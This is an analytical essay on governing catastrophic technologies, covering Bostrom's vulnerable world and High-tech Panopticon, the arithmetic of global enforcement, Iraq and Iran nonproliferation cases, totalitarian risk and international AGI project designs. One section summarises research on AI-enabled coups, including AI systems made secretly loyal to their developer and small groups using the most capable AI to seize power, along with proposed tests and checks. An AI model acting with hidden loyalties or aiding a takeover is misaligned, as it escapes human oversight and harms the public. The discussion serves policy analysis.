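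Secrecy can still give people time to replace vulnerable systems. If replacement takes five years and a hostile state has a 20% chance each year of finding the weakness independently, it has a 67% chance of finding it before the work is complete. If secrecy halved the yearly chance, the total would fall to 41%. Replacing the systems in two years would lower it to 36% even without secrecy, and doing both would lower it to 19%. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Faster replacement can't protect messages that spies have already recorded in the hope of reading them later.

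Unlike keeping a known flaw secret, pausing research might prevent American researchers from learning which other systems need replacing. The request would also be hard to enforce, since a company could continue the work on computers it uses for everything else. VandeHei reports that the NSA has been examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers the handling of the encryption problem smart, but outsiders cannot judge restrictions whose existence the agency disputes.

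### Proposals for an AI treaty

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that an international arrangement is needed because voluntary pauses are isolated, uneven and impossible to verify (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also asked countries to share information about serious accidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a system of testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

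The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which gives all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use both to agree on common standards and ways to verify risks. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members need not apply it to national security.

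The United States has so far preferred promises from companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the White House Accord, which technology executives signed in September, as focused mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

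Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, several of which Hatz describes. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA. Under "Chips for Peace", countries that regulated their own advanced AI would share its benefits and jointly withhold chips from those that refused to join. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the 1946 idea of an international body that controls the technology itself. An inspection agency would need to track chips and visit undeclared sites, because inspecting only declared data centres could repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq.

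Any of these plans could fail for the same reason as Baruch's. The United States leads in AI, and a treaty that froze everyone's position would look to China like an attempt to preserve that lead. Washington would be just as reluctant to accept an agreement that let China catch up first. Both countries could instead limit their largest data centres at the same time, in small steps that each could check before taking the next. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be and see some benefit in mutual restraint. The superpowers took until 1968 to reach that point with nuclear weapons, and by then five countries had tested a bomb.

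## Enforcing a worldwide ban

Inspectors can monitor enrichment plants and chip factories because there are few of them and they are hard to hide. If people could make a catastrophic weapon from ordinary materials, a world police would have to watch the people instead. In every country, it would need to notice when someone was preparing an attack, distinguish this from lawful activity and reach the person in time.

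The difficulty of each task depends on the weapon. Growing a pathogen might take months, which gives the police time, but it could look like vaccine research. A bomb made of metal, glass and a battery, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, would look more suspicious, but somebody might finish it in an afternoon. A patrol that needs half an hour to arrive must be alerted at least that long before the bomb is ready. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state could already deal with a considerable share of such weapons by making full use of existing technology.

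### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. It is named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (Bostrom's names are deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs interpret the video and sound in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software monitor the officials.

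Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. That would be about $1.15 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. The $140 figure illustrates what would be affordable and is not an estimate of the actual cost. Even if the equipment were free, $140 would buy only 14 hours of work at $10 an hour, or just over two minutes a day for each person, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, if it worked as advertised.

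He offers the Panopticon as a vignette rather than a plan. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such policing because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether it would be worth having on balance.

A government that waited for the danger to appear would probably act too late, because the Panopticon would take years to build and someone might turn a newly published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the Panopticon in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, though any later dictator could then use it.

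A cheaper version would tag only people the authorities already considered risky. If that were one person in a thousand, it would cost about $1.15 billion a year at $140 each. But if the list missed 10% of the people planning an attack, nobody would be watching those people.

### How many attempts must fail

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean at least 8,200 potential attackers among 8.2 billion people. If 8,200 people each tried once a year, they would make 820,000 attempts in a century. To limit successful attacks to one a century, the police would have to stop about 99.9999% of attempts.

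| Share of attempts stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 a year |
| 99.9% | 8 a year |
| 99.99% | One every 15 months |
| 99.999% | One every 12 years |
| 99.9999% | One every 122 years |

Existing security checks are nowhere near this reliable. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover agents got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

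Several imperfect checks together could let far fewer attempts through than any one alone. If three independent checks each stopped 99% of attempts, only one attempt in a million would get past all of them. The checks might be restrictions on supplies, tip-offs from acquaintances, and the tags. But they have to fail independently, and the parts of the Panopticon would not. An attacker who learned to fool the software would also get past the official, who sees only what the software flags.

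The target of 99.9999% depends on several assumptions, some of which may make the task look harder than it is. The calculation assumes that every willing person has the necessary skill and materials. If only one in a hundred had them, there would be 82 attempts a year, and the police could miss one in 8,200 and still meet the target. The calculation also assumes that the same people can try again every year. If people instead stayed willing for 50 years on average and the police jailed each of them at the first attempt, then once the original 8,200 were in prison, only about 164 newly willing people would try each year. The police would then need to stop 99.994% of them.

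Other assumptions make enforcement look easier. The calculation allows an average of one successful attack a century, which might be bearable if each attack destroyed a city, but not if a single attack could kill billions. Even that average means a 63% chance of at least one successful attack in any given century. The calculation also excludes accidents.

### Eight million innocent suspects

The police would also have to avoid harassing innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 8 billion people in a year, it would flag 8 million innocent people. Even if it also flagged all of the 8,000 or so plotters, only about 1 in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be plotters.

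An error rate of 0.1% a year is also optimistic. A tag that assessed its wearer once every waking hour would make nearly 6,000 assessments a year, so this rate would allow only one false alarm in about 6 million assessments. An error rate of 0.1% a day would produce 8 million false alarms every day, and the average person would come under suspicion about once every three years.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how officials respond to it. Spending an hour on each of the 8 million cases would take about 4,500 full-time staff worldwide. Spending a week on each would take about 180,000, far fewer than the police of a large country. Most of the innocent might face only an awkward question. Jailing them all, however, would add more than two thirds to the world's prison population of about 11 million.

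Governments might be tempted to jail everyone the software flags after an attack. Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The software in the example flags a thousand innocent people per plotter, so it would have to flag a tenth as many to meet even that standard.

A second check would help the innocent but could let plotters go. Suppose investigators clear 99% of the innocent people and hold 99% of the plotters. They would hold 80,000 innocent people and 7,920 plotters, so about one prisoner in 11 would be guilty. They would also release 80 plotters a year, but the police must miss no more than one a century. The authorities could keep watching those they released, but they could not reduce both kinds of error just by being stricter.

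A ban would also need exceptions, because vaccine researchers have to work with dangerous viruses. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, by the libertarian writer Max Borders, objects that officially approved scientists can cause a catastrophe too. Borders assumes Covid came from government-funded research in Wuhan, which nobody has established. The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant is a better example, because the staff had their government's full permission and better surveillance of garages would not have prevented the leak.

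### Countries that refuse

The system has to work everywhere. If one person in a million attempts an attack each year, a country of 10 million people that refused to install the system would have ten attempts a year with nobody trying to stop them. Near-perfect policing in the rest of the world would then be almost useless against a weapon that could kill billions.

Bostrom compares a country that refuses to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He concludes that some technologies would require strong global governance as well as strong policing. Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking one another, and he notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at controlling their own people.

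The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an authority that could compel a country to comply. It can order all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorize them to use force, but it has no army. A decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members, which are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Council can therefore act against a small country that no permanent member wants to protect, but a permanent member can block any action against itself.

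The UN Security Council, for example, imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and repeatedly tightened them until 2017, by which time North Korea had carried out six tests. In 2022, Russia and China vetoed further sanctions. In 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored compliance with the existing ones.

Sanctions had more effect on Iran, which depended on selling oil. The Council first demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. After years of increasing economic pressure, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit enrichment to 3.67% and accept close inspection. The agreement also kept permanent members from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

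The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. According to the EU (2026), this restored six Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Russia and China rejected the result. A year later, Iran still had not allowed inspectors to verify whether it had suspended enrichment.

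Sanctions work by imposing economic losses on a country for its government's choices. In Iran's case, it took nine years to get from the UN Security Council's first demand that it suspend uranium enrichment to the 2015 agreement. That may be fast enough when a country needs years to enrich uranium, but it would be far too slow if a country sheltered people who could make a weapon in a week.

### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

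Some governments have used force instead. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected the site. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but did not punish Israel.

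The raid removed one route to a bomb but may have made Iraq more determined to find another. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one afterwards. The new programme relied on enriching uranium, which was slower. Ten years after the raid, Iraq still had no bomb, but it had a large secret programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

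In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons had found no stockpiles, but wanted several more months to answer their remaining questions. France threatened to veto a resolution authorizing war, and the United States and Britain invaded without the resolution.

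American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The case for war had rested partly on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges but Iraq wanted for rockets. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a weapons programme before and had often obstructed inspectors. But the false alarm led to a war, and more than 100,000 civilians died in it and its aftermath. The inspectors in Iraq had been closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, and giving them more time would have done much less harm than invading.

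### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder case because the dangerous material certainly existed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, but the EU sees no credible civilian reason for such a stockpile.

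On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. The inspection never took place because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. Reuters correspondent Murphy (2026) reports in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

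The bombing lasted 12 days. Iran agreed in September to a procedure for letting inspectors return, then cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board demanded more information. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a longer war.

| | Before the first attack | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three enrichment plants known to be operating | Working | Destroyed or badly damaged |
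| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Unknown |
| New plant at Isfahan | Inspection due the next day | Location unknown |
| Declared sites open to inspectors | All | Only the Bushehr power plant |

The attacks did a lot of damage, which has probably delayed any attempt to build a bomb. But the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% enriched uranium survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images in early 2026. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reports that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but not stopped it. Satellite images showed repairs at two other sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at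 the main enrichment sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

The missing uranium matters because most of the enrichment work is already done. Fewer than 100 of the simplest centrifuges could turn it into enough material for one bomb in a year, while a country starting with natural uranium would need about 6,000. A plant that small would be much easier to hide than the ones the attackers bombed. The IAEA cannot say whether Iran has such a plant, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing worry about the uninspected plant at Isfahan.

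Iran and Western governments blame each other for the loss of inspections. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the agency's board in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

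Both accounts are partly right. The IAEA stopped its inspections because of the attacks, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Iran had also restricted inspections long before the bombing. Inspectors had not seen its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they already did not know how many centrifuges it had. Still, a government that expects more bombing has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

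Diplomacy has not yet repaired the damage. A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to American officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within days, Iran said it would not admit inspectors to the bombed sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. The United States and Iran were still negotiating in November.

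### Policing and the use of force by powerful states

A police officer and a vigilante may both stop a burglar, but the officer acts under a law that also binds the police, and a court judges the evidence. By that standard, the attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on Iran were not policing, because the attackers judged the evidence themselves and had no authorization from the Security Council. Israel, which bombed both countries, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. When the attacks on Iran began, the IAEA's director general reminded its board of resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter.

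| | Who judged the evidence? | Did the Council authorize force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed, secret programme followed |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | UN and IAEA inspectors | Yes, to free Kuwait | Weapons programmes dismantled |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States and its allies | Not explicitly | No stockpiles found |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Israel and the United States | No | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

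The disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War came closest to policing under common rules, and it worked best. The UN Security Council had set the terms, and inspectors, who had the right to go anywhere, found and destroyed what Iraq had hidden. But Iraq had just lost a war it had started by invading Kuwait, and the Council had authorized force to free Kuwait, not to enforce a weapons ban. Few countries would accept such inspections without a similar defeat. The success was also hard to prove, which helped lead to the invasion of 2003.

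Powerful states can sometimes act faster than the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. If a country were about to release a deadly virus, few people would want to wait for a vote. Bostrom's vulnerable world argument would even allow one dominant superpower to impose controls on everyone else in an emergency, since it requires only that somebody be able to prevent the catastrophe. No state has that much power today. The United States, for example, could not force China or Russia to accept inspectors without risking a nuclear war.

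A ban that depends on such states therefore applies mainly to countries too weak to resist, and it gives them a reason to become stronger. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 during an uprising backed by NATO air strikes. North Korea's government called Libya's disarmament a trick that had left the country open to invasion. It kept its own nuclear weapons, and no country has bombed its nuclear sites.

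## The danger of the enforcer, and when it is worth accepting

North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons partly because no authority is strong enough to disarm every country that refuses to give them up. An authority that strong would solve this problem, but nobody could disarm it. If it became a tyranny, that would also be a catastrophe, and possibly a permanent one.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Totalitarian governments, such as Hitler's and Stalin's, try to control almost everything their subjects do. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease in that time, and rose to 25% if it fell to one.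 He therefore saw political unification as the source of nearly all the danger. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan repeated the chapter's warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

### What has ended tyrannies so far

Most totalitarian regimes have been fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident.

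*Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes the end of totalitarian regimes to outside enemies, resistance at home, and the death of leaders whose successors relax their rule. A world government would have no outside enemies. The kind of surveillance Bostrom describes could expose a resistance movement before it grew, and an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes indefinitely after the ruler died.

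The article estimates a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, or about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, so the two guesses are close. The 0.3% includes other routes to permanent rule, such as conquest, and doesn't show how much a world police would add to the risk.

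Foreign countries also give people somewhere to go. About three million East Germans moved to the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin supports open borders and opposes world government, both because people need to be able to leave a bad government. Somin adds that the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Under a single world government, people would have no better-run country to compare with their own.

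A world government could begin as a democracy and lose its freedom later. Somin imagines one with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which comes to about 63% over a century. (The essay gives 37%, but that is the chance that democracy survives.) But the yearly risk might fall over time. *Singleton*, a LessWrong post about world government, suggests from an informal look at history that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If the risk began at 1% a year and shrank by a tenth each year, the total would never exceed 10%.

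A faction could take over without a coup. When Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, the post seemed merely administrative, but it let him choose officials across the country, and they later backed him against his rivals. Whoever appointed the inspectors of a world police would have a similar opportunity, along with access to other people's secrets.

Even an honest authority could do great harm by imposing a mistake everywhere. In 1948 the Soviet government endorsed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and suppressed genetics until the mid-1960s. Biologists abroad kept working and discovered the structure of DNA, so Soviet biologists could learn from their work when the ban ended. If a world authority had made the same mistake, nobody could legally have done the research to show that it was wrong. An authority that decides which research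 is too dangerous would have to make scientific judgements like this all the time.

### AI and the people a coup needs

People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove the need for that help. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could sell the army systems that are secretly loyal to the developer. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

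The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of such a coup within 30 years. A coup need not produce a world government or last forever, so this figure isn't comparable with Caplan's. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he discussed coups by companies as well as by heads of government.

The possibility of a coup counts both for and against a world authority. An authority with sole control of the best AI would be an obvious target for plotters, but without one, plotters might seize a powerful country instead. Suppose the chance of such a national coup is 10% without an authority, and an authority that inspects AI systems for hidden loyalties would cut it to 4%. If the authority itself had an 8% chance of falling to plotters, the total risk would be just under 12%, less than 2 percentage points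 higher than without the authority.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures that would make a coup harder with or without a world authority. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to take part, outsiders could test them for secret loyalties, and several institutions could have access to the most capable systems.

### Acting in humanity's name

A world police force would claim to protect humanity, and somebody would have to decide what that required. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) raises this problem in response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat human survival as a security matter, much as they treat national survival. Sears drew on a theory of how leaders justify emergency measures by declaring that something people value is under threat.

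Hobson and Corry object that a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm later. Unlike a war, the possibility that someone will misuse biology never ends, so emergency powers justified by it might never end either. They also fear that the policy would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", because powerful countries would decide what counted as a danger.

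The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites support this worry, because the attackers decided for themselves how dangerous Iran was. But Hobson and Corry give no reason to think the risks are small, and an engineered virus would kill people in weak countries too. Their criticism matters most for deciding who gets a vote in a world authority and who can declare that an emergency has ended.

### The case for a single authority

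In the 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?*, Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve problems that rivals cannot, such as arms races. It might be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and it could leave most of daily life alone if it could prevent threats to itself. Bostrom accepted that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, develop the argument using theories of international relations. They argue that any arrangement from a close union of sovereign states to a full world state would make human extinction less likely, because great powers would be less likely to fight each other and would have less reason to build dangerous weapons in a hurry. For example, a government with no rivals would hardly have wanted the Soviet Union's biological programme, which could produce up to 90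 tons of smallpox for use as a weapon.

Trust between countries would also make some protective technologies safer to build. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger in a divided world, because a country that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unification would help much. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have only some 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the US government has. Jebari and Adler reply that unification helps by removing the rivalry, regardless of how much anyone cares about extinction. This is a good answer because each side in an arms race may care a great deal about survival and still build the weapons.

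Jebari and Adler also think some form of world governance will probably emerge within a few centuries. The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects a world state in about 200 years, because nothing else could guarantee that people and nations recognize one another as equals. Others expect trade and shared institutions to bind countries together, and trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who expects great powers always to compete, argues that states will not entrust their safety to institutions, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the rest. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and nuclear-powered ships have made oceans less of a barrier. But these technologies are little help in invading a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

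Their case is mainly about governments. They think terrorist attacks are unlikely to cause extinction, whereas Bostrom worries about future weapons with which a few people could kill billions. Ending the rivalry between America and China would not stop those people. Stopping them would also require closely policing individuals, which is the power a tyrant would find most useful.

A reader of *Singleton* doubted that even war would disappear under a single authority, because conflicts between states might become conflicts between groups inside one state. Civil wars do happen under national governments. A civil war under a single authority would probably be less dangerous than a war between great powers, unless the rebels captured the authority's weapons.

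### Limiting the enforcer's power

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, accepts that states cannot stay safe with nuclear weapons and no common authority, but he also rejects a world state. Jebari and Adler describe his alternative, a union in which states restrain one another. Governments would keep fewer weapons ready for use, separate them from the people who could order an attack, and slow down any launch. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. For example, countries could store warheads far from their missiles, with foreign officials holding some of the keys. A leader would then need time and other people's consent to launch, and a faction that captured one office would not control the weapons.

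This plan is well suited to weapons that governments already own. The great powers would still have to accept it, and each would worry about being the first to put its missiles out of reach. It would also do little to stop a person growing a virus at home.

Another safeguard is to give the authority power over only one technology, as the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have done. Somin doubts that such limits would last, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. The chemical weapons inspectorate is a counterexample, because it has operated since 1997 without taking over anything else. But it has no police force, so it has little power it could use to expand.

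The technology largely determines whether an enforcer's mandate can be narrow. Inspectors who guard enriched uranium see little of ordinary life, but an enforcer able to search every home for a homemade virus can also find dissidents. The enforcer is therefore most dangerous when the technology is hardest to control by other means.

The authority's powers could expire unless its members renewed them. If renewal needed every member's consent, a single veto could end those powers, just as a single veto could restore the sanctions on Iran under the 2015 agreement. This rule would protect members against tyranny, but it would also let any one of them remove everyone's protection while the danger remained.

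Legislatures often renew temporary powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators broad access to business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The power was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in 2020. A world police might also refuse to disband. Its member states could force it to disband only if they had kept enough military power to resist it, but then it could not reliably disarm them.

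### A single project to build AGI

These choices may become urgent if one organization builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how powerful the leading project could become relative to the rest of the world. The project's advantage would be greatest if progress were very fast, continued for a long time and needed little from outsiders. The project might then become a world government in practice, much as Nozick's protection agency became a state by being the strongest in its area.

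Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine democracies found a joint project to build AGI: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and share benefits with countries that agreed not to compete.

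The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. But decisions about the AI's values, release or use would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, but every founder would have access to switches that could shut them down. The founders would also divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that nobody could use the model unless six of them agreed.

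If each of the nine governments has an independent 10% chance of coming under the control of people who would misuse AGI, the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 16,000. But the same war, economic crisis or political movement could affect many of them at once. If there is a 2% chance of an upheaval that corrupts six or more governments, the risk is at least 2%, however well the encryption works.

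The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The model is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's temporary agreement gave the United States 61% of the votes, and the permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped any member at 40%. The precedent is encouraging, but satellites did not give the United States the means to overpower the other members. A government that controlled AGI might have much less reason to give up votes.

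*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, without arguing for or against one. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with binding authority. The developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to start training a model, use it internally or give it access to more systems. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could halt training at once, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.

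These rules would help a careful government avoid an accident. A single project could also pause without losing ground to a careless American competitor. But the same country would control every check on the project, and a president willing to ignore Congress could also ignore the board. Forethought's shared switches and divided weights are more useful against that danger, because the people who hold them live under other governments. However, any one of nine governments could stop the project by mistake or to extort concessions.

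### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Central control is worth accepting if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it adds. As a formula, the test is

(fall in the risk of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe) > (added risk of tyranny × loss from tyranny) + running costs

Suppose the authority would cut the risk of a catastrophe over the next century from 10% to 4%, and tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Ignoring running costs, the authority is worth having only if it adds less than 12 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, because a 12-point rise in that risk would cancel out the 6-point fall in the risk of catastrophe.

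Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the test helps organize the arguments but is not a finding about world government. It does show how much the answer depends on each assumption.

| Change to the example | Break-even point for the added risk of tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Running costs equal 1% of the loss from catastrophe | 10% |
| Tyranny is as bad as catastrophe | 6% |
| Control cuts the risk of catastrophe only to 8% | 4% |
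| Tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 3% |
| Better defences alone would cut the risk to 5% | 2% |
| The risk starts at 1%, and control cuts it to 0.4% | 1.2% |

At Bostrom's illustrative $140 per person a year, running worldwide surveillance would cost about $115 trillion over a century. If the catastrophe would kill 15% of humanity, cutting its risk by 6 percentage points would save about 74 million lives on average, at a cost of roughly $1.6 million each. That is well below the $10 million that Econlib gives as a standard value of a life, but much more than many poor countries could pay.

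A world police should be compared with the best alternative, so defences make a great difference. If air filters, vaccines and secure software would cut a 10% risk to 5%, a world police that would cut it to 4% should be credited with only one percentage point of the reduction. Defences could hardly stop a homemade atomic bomb, so the break-even point in that case would stay near 12%.

Caplan's estimate of 25% for a world with only one country is well above that point. But it covers a thousand years and assumes a full world government, so an inspectorate with a single task might be much safer. If 80,000 Hours' estimate of 0.3% per century were right and a world police multiplied it by ten, the added risk would be less than 3 percentage points, well below that point. People who agree on the risk of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether to build the authority.

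Whether tyranny is worse than catastrophe depends on how long each would last. If a disaster killed 15% of humanity, the survivors could rebuild, perhaps within a few generations, but people under a permanent tyranny could never recover. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas even a brutal government might fall one day. Some people insist that a world government must have a particular safeguard. *Singleton* asks them whether they would prefer human extinction to life in one of today's democracies that lacks it.

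How long the authority lasts can also reverse the answer. Suppose it adds a 0.5% chance of tyranny each year, and the whole 6-point benefit comes in the first 20 years, before better defences are ready. An authority that closed after 20 years would add a risk of just under 10% and pass the test, while one that stayed for a century would add about 39% and fail badly. An expiry date is very valuable when the danger is temporary, if the authority obeys it.

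A catastrophe might lead to tyranny if frightened survivors gave a ruler unlimited powers. If this happened after one catastrophe in three, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points would also lower the risk of tyranny by 2 points, and the authority could carry a 14% risk of becoming a tyranny before failing the test. But a tyrant might also cause a catastrophe. The Soviet Union policed its citizens closely while secretly producing anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons, so an authority that became a tyranny might stop protecting anyone.

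The test adds up losses across all of humanity, so it doesn't show how unequally they might fall. A rich democracy that helped run the authority would have less to fear from it than a small country with no vote. If tyranny would be a quarter as bad as catastrophe for the democracy and twice as bad for the small country, their break-even points would be 24% and 3%. Both could reason correctly from the same facts and still disagree about whether to join.

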